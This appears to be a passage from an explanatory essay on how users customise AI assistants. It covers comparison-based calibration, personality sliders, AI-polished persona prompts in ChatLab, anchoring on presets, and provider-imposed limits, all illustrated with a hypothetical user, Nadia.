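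CALIBRATE scored high even though the strength it set had almost no correlation (0.04) with the replies people got. Participants seem to have corrected the setting by typing. One person's calibration ended at −75, strongly towards budget gifts, so they kept asking for more luxurious ones. The best match in the experiment may therefore have come from combining a rough starting point with written corrections.

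The way CALIBRATE works makes such errors likely. Suppose Nadia compares replies at −50 and 50 and slightly prefers the one at 50. The other strength then moves halfway towards it, to 0. If she now slightly prefers the reply at 0, the 50 moves to 25, and the system might settle on the average, 12.5. But if her real preference was −40 and her first answer was a mistake, more comparisons can narrow the range but never bring it back to −40, because the two strengths only move towards each other.

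On average, participants were about equally satisfied with all four designs, but most had a clear favourite. None of these favourites was prompting alone, which would happen only about 2 percent of the time if all four designs were equally appealing. CALIBRATE matched people's tastes best but was the least popular of the adjustable designs, so the agent that fits people best may not be the one they most like adjusting.

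In interviews, people who preferred the slider said they wanted to be in control. Those who preferred LEARN wanted to talk normally and let the system work out the rest, though one participant felt judged when it displayed what it had inferred. Another participant said that a person and an AI can define the same word differently, and that comparing replies avoids this problem. To satisfy all of them, a company would have to offer several ways to adjust an agent, which gives users one more thing to choose.

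### Settings that change with the conversation

People also want different things from an assistant depending on what they are talking about. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), sixty people used a chatbot with eight five-position sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience. Participants discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a team they had to lead. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could change one after every exchange.

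Eight such sliders allow 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, but people's final settings fell into three groups for the deadline, two for the nightmare and five for the team. For the deadline, 47 percent ended with a warm, lively partner and 38 percent with a calm assistant that scored low on nearly everything except being helpful. A few presets for each kind of conversation might therefore cover much of what people want. But with only sixty people, the analysis couldn't have detected many small groups, and people within a group still differed.

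In the nightmare conversation, 63 percent of participants moved sliders back and forth in response to the chatbot's replies. This suggests that people can't fully specify a personality in advance, but the experiment invited them to consider a change after every exchange, and ordinary users might never consider one. A ChatGPT personality applies to every chat, so Nadia would have to go back to the settings, or type an instruction, each time she switched from her mail to talking about a bad dream.

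The sliders were also hard to use. Fifteen of the sixty participants noticed little effect from moving them, and one found it hard to imagine what all eight would do together. Seven asked for presets, such as a business coach, that they could then fine-tune. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend such presets, with detailed controls for users who want them and a clear label for the combined result.

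They also suggest guaranteeing some traits by default, including decency and engagement, because people rarely adjusted them and often called them important. But the 38 percent who wanted a calm assistant for the deadline had set engagement low, and a fixed minimum would have made the chatbot livelier than they wanted.

Participants trusted this chatbot 0.28 points more, on a five-point scale, than they had said they trusted automated agents in general. No group used the same chatbot without sliders, so the sliders may not be the reason for the difference.

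### Help with the writing

A slider can only adjust a trait that somebody has thought of. Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing Emotional Support*, let people write whatever they wanted. Their website, ChatLab, had text boxes with open-ended hints, where users described their background and the persona they wanted. Users could then press a "polish" button to have GPT-4 turn their notes into a clearer prompt, which they could edit before using it.

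Zheng and colleagues were wary of offering ready-made personas, because people may choose from a list instead of exploring their own ideas. Over seven to ten days, 22 people in mainland China who felt lonely built 118 personas. One participant practised talking to a PhD supervisor, one had an electronic dog, and another spoke to a version of the husband she couldn't contact. No one could have prepared these personas in advance, because many of them depended on facts about a single person's life.

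The number would probably be lower outside an experiment, because the researchers encouraged participants to be creative and sent daily reminders. Even then, some participants did little customising, including one who left the chatbot uncustomised for 38 of 46 exchanges.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether polished prompts worked better than the originals. AI-written prompts did well in the lottery experiment, with a match rate of 73 percent, but Claude wrote them from thirteen real decisions. A polishing tool has only what the user typed, so it can make Nadia's instructions clearer but can't add that her father has trouble with stairs.

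An AI that interviews Nadia could find this out by asking about the last dinner that went badly. General questions about her taste in restaurants might miss it. The AI could then draft the instructions and test them on a few invented cases. If the draft says to accept nothing on a Sunday, it could ask what to do when her sister's birthday falls on one. Nadia would only have to answer, and each answer could add an exception she hadn't thought to write down.

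Some of ChatGPT's features already work by drafting something for the user to correct. Since February 2026, people have been able to edit the plan for a long research task before it starts. ChatGPT also summarizes what it remembers about a user, who can type a correction or highlight any part that is wrong. Users don't have to start from nothing, but they notice errors in a draft much more easily than omissions. Nadia would object at once if the summary called her a vegetarian, but she could read it twice without noticing that it doesn't mention her father.

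### What editing can't fix

People who edit a preset may stay too close to it, for many of the same reasons that they keep defaults. Suppose Nadia's ideal is 0.4 on a scale of how much an agent does without asking, and she always stops halfway between the starting point and her ideal. She ends up at 0.25 if the preset is at 0.1, and at 0.6 if it's at 0.8. She would feel that she had customised the agent in both cases, but the results differ only because the company chose a different starting point.

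None of these three studies tested this by giving people different presets to edit. In the experiment with eight sliders, everyone saw the same three example personalities beforehand, including a "Warm Supporter" and a "Blunt Expert", which may have influenced where they set the sliders. Nadia could test this herself by editing Friendly one week and Efficient the next. If she ends up with nearly the same assistant both times, the starting point probably didn't matter much.

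Users also can't edit an agent beyond what its provider allows. Several ChatLab users wanted a persona with a temper, but found the replies "too neutral and calm" whatever they wrote. One woman, whose family had favoured boys, asked the chatbot to play a mother who neglected her daughters, but it treated them fairly. She found it comforting to see how a fair mother might have behaved. Such limits may therefore help some users, though the participant who wanted to rehearse an argument with an irritable adviser gained nothing from them.

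The provider can also change the default that users adjust from. In ChatGPT, choosing more warmth presumably means warmer than the default, and OpenAI rewrote the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant about a month after it introduced the control. A user who chose her settings in December may have had a slightly different assistant by the end of January without changing any of them.
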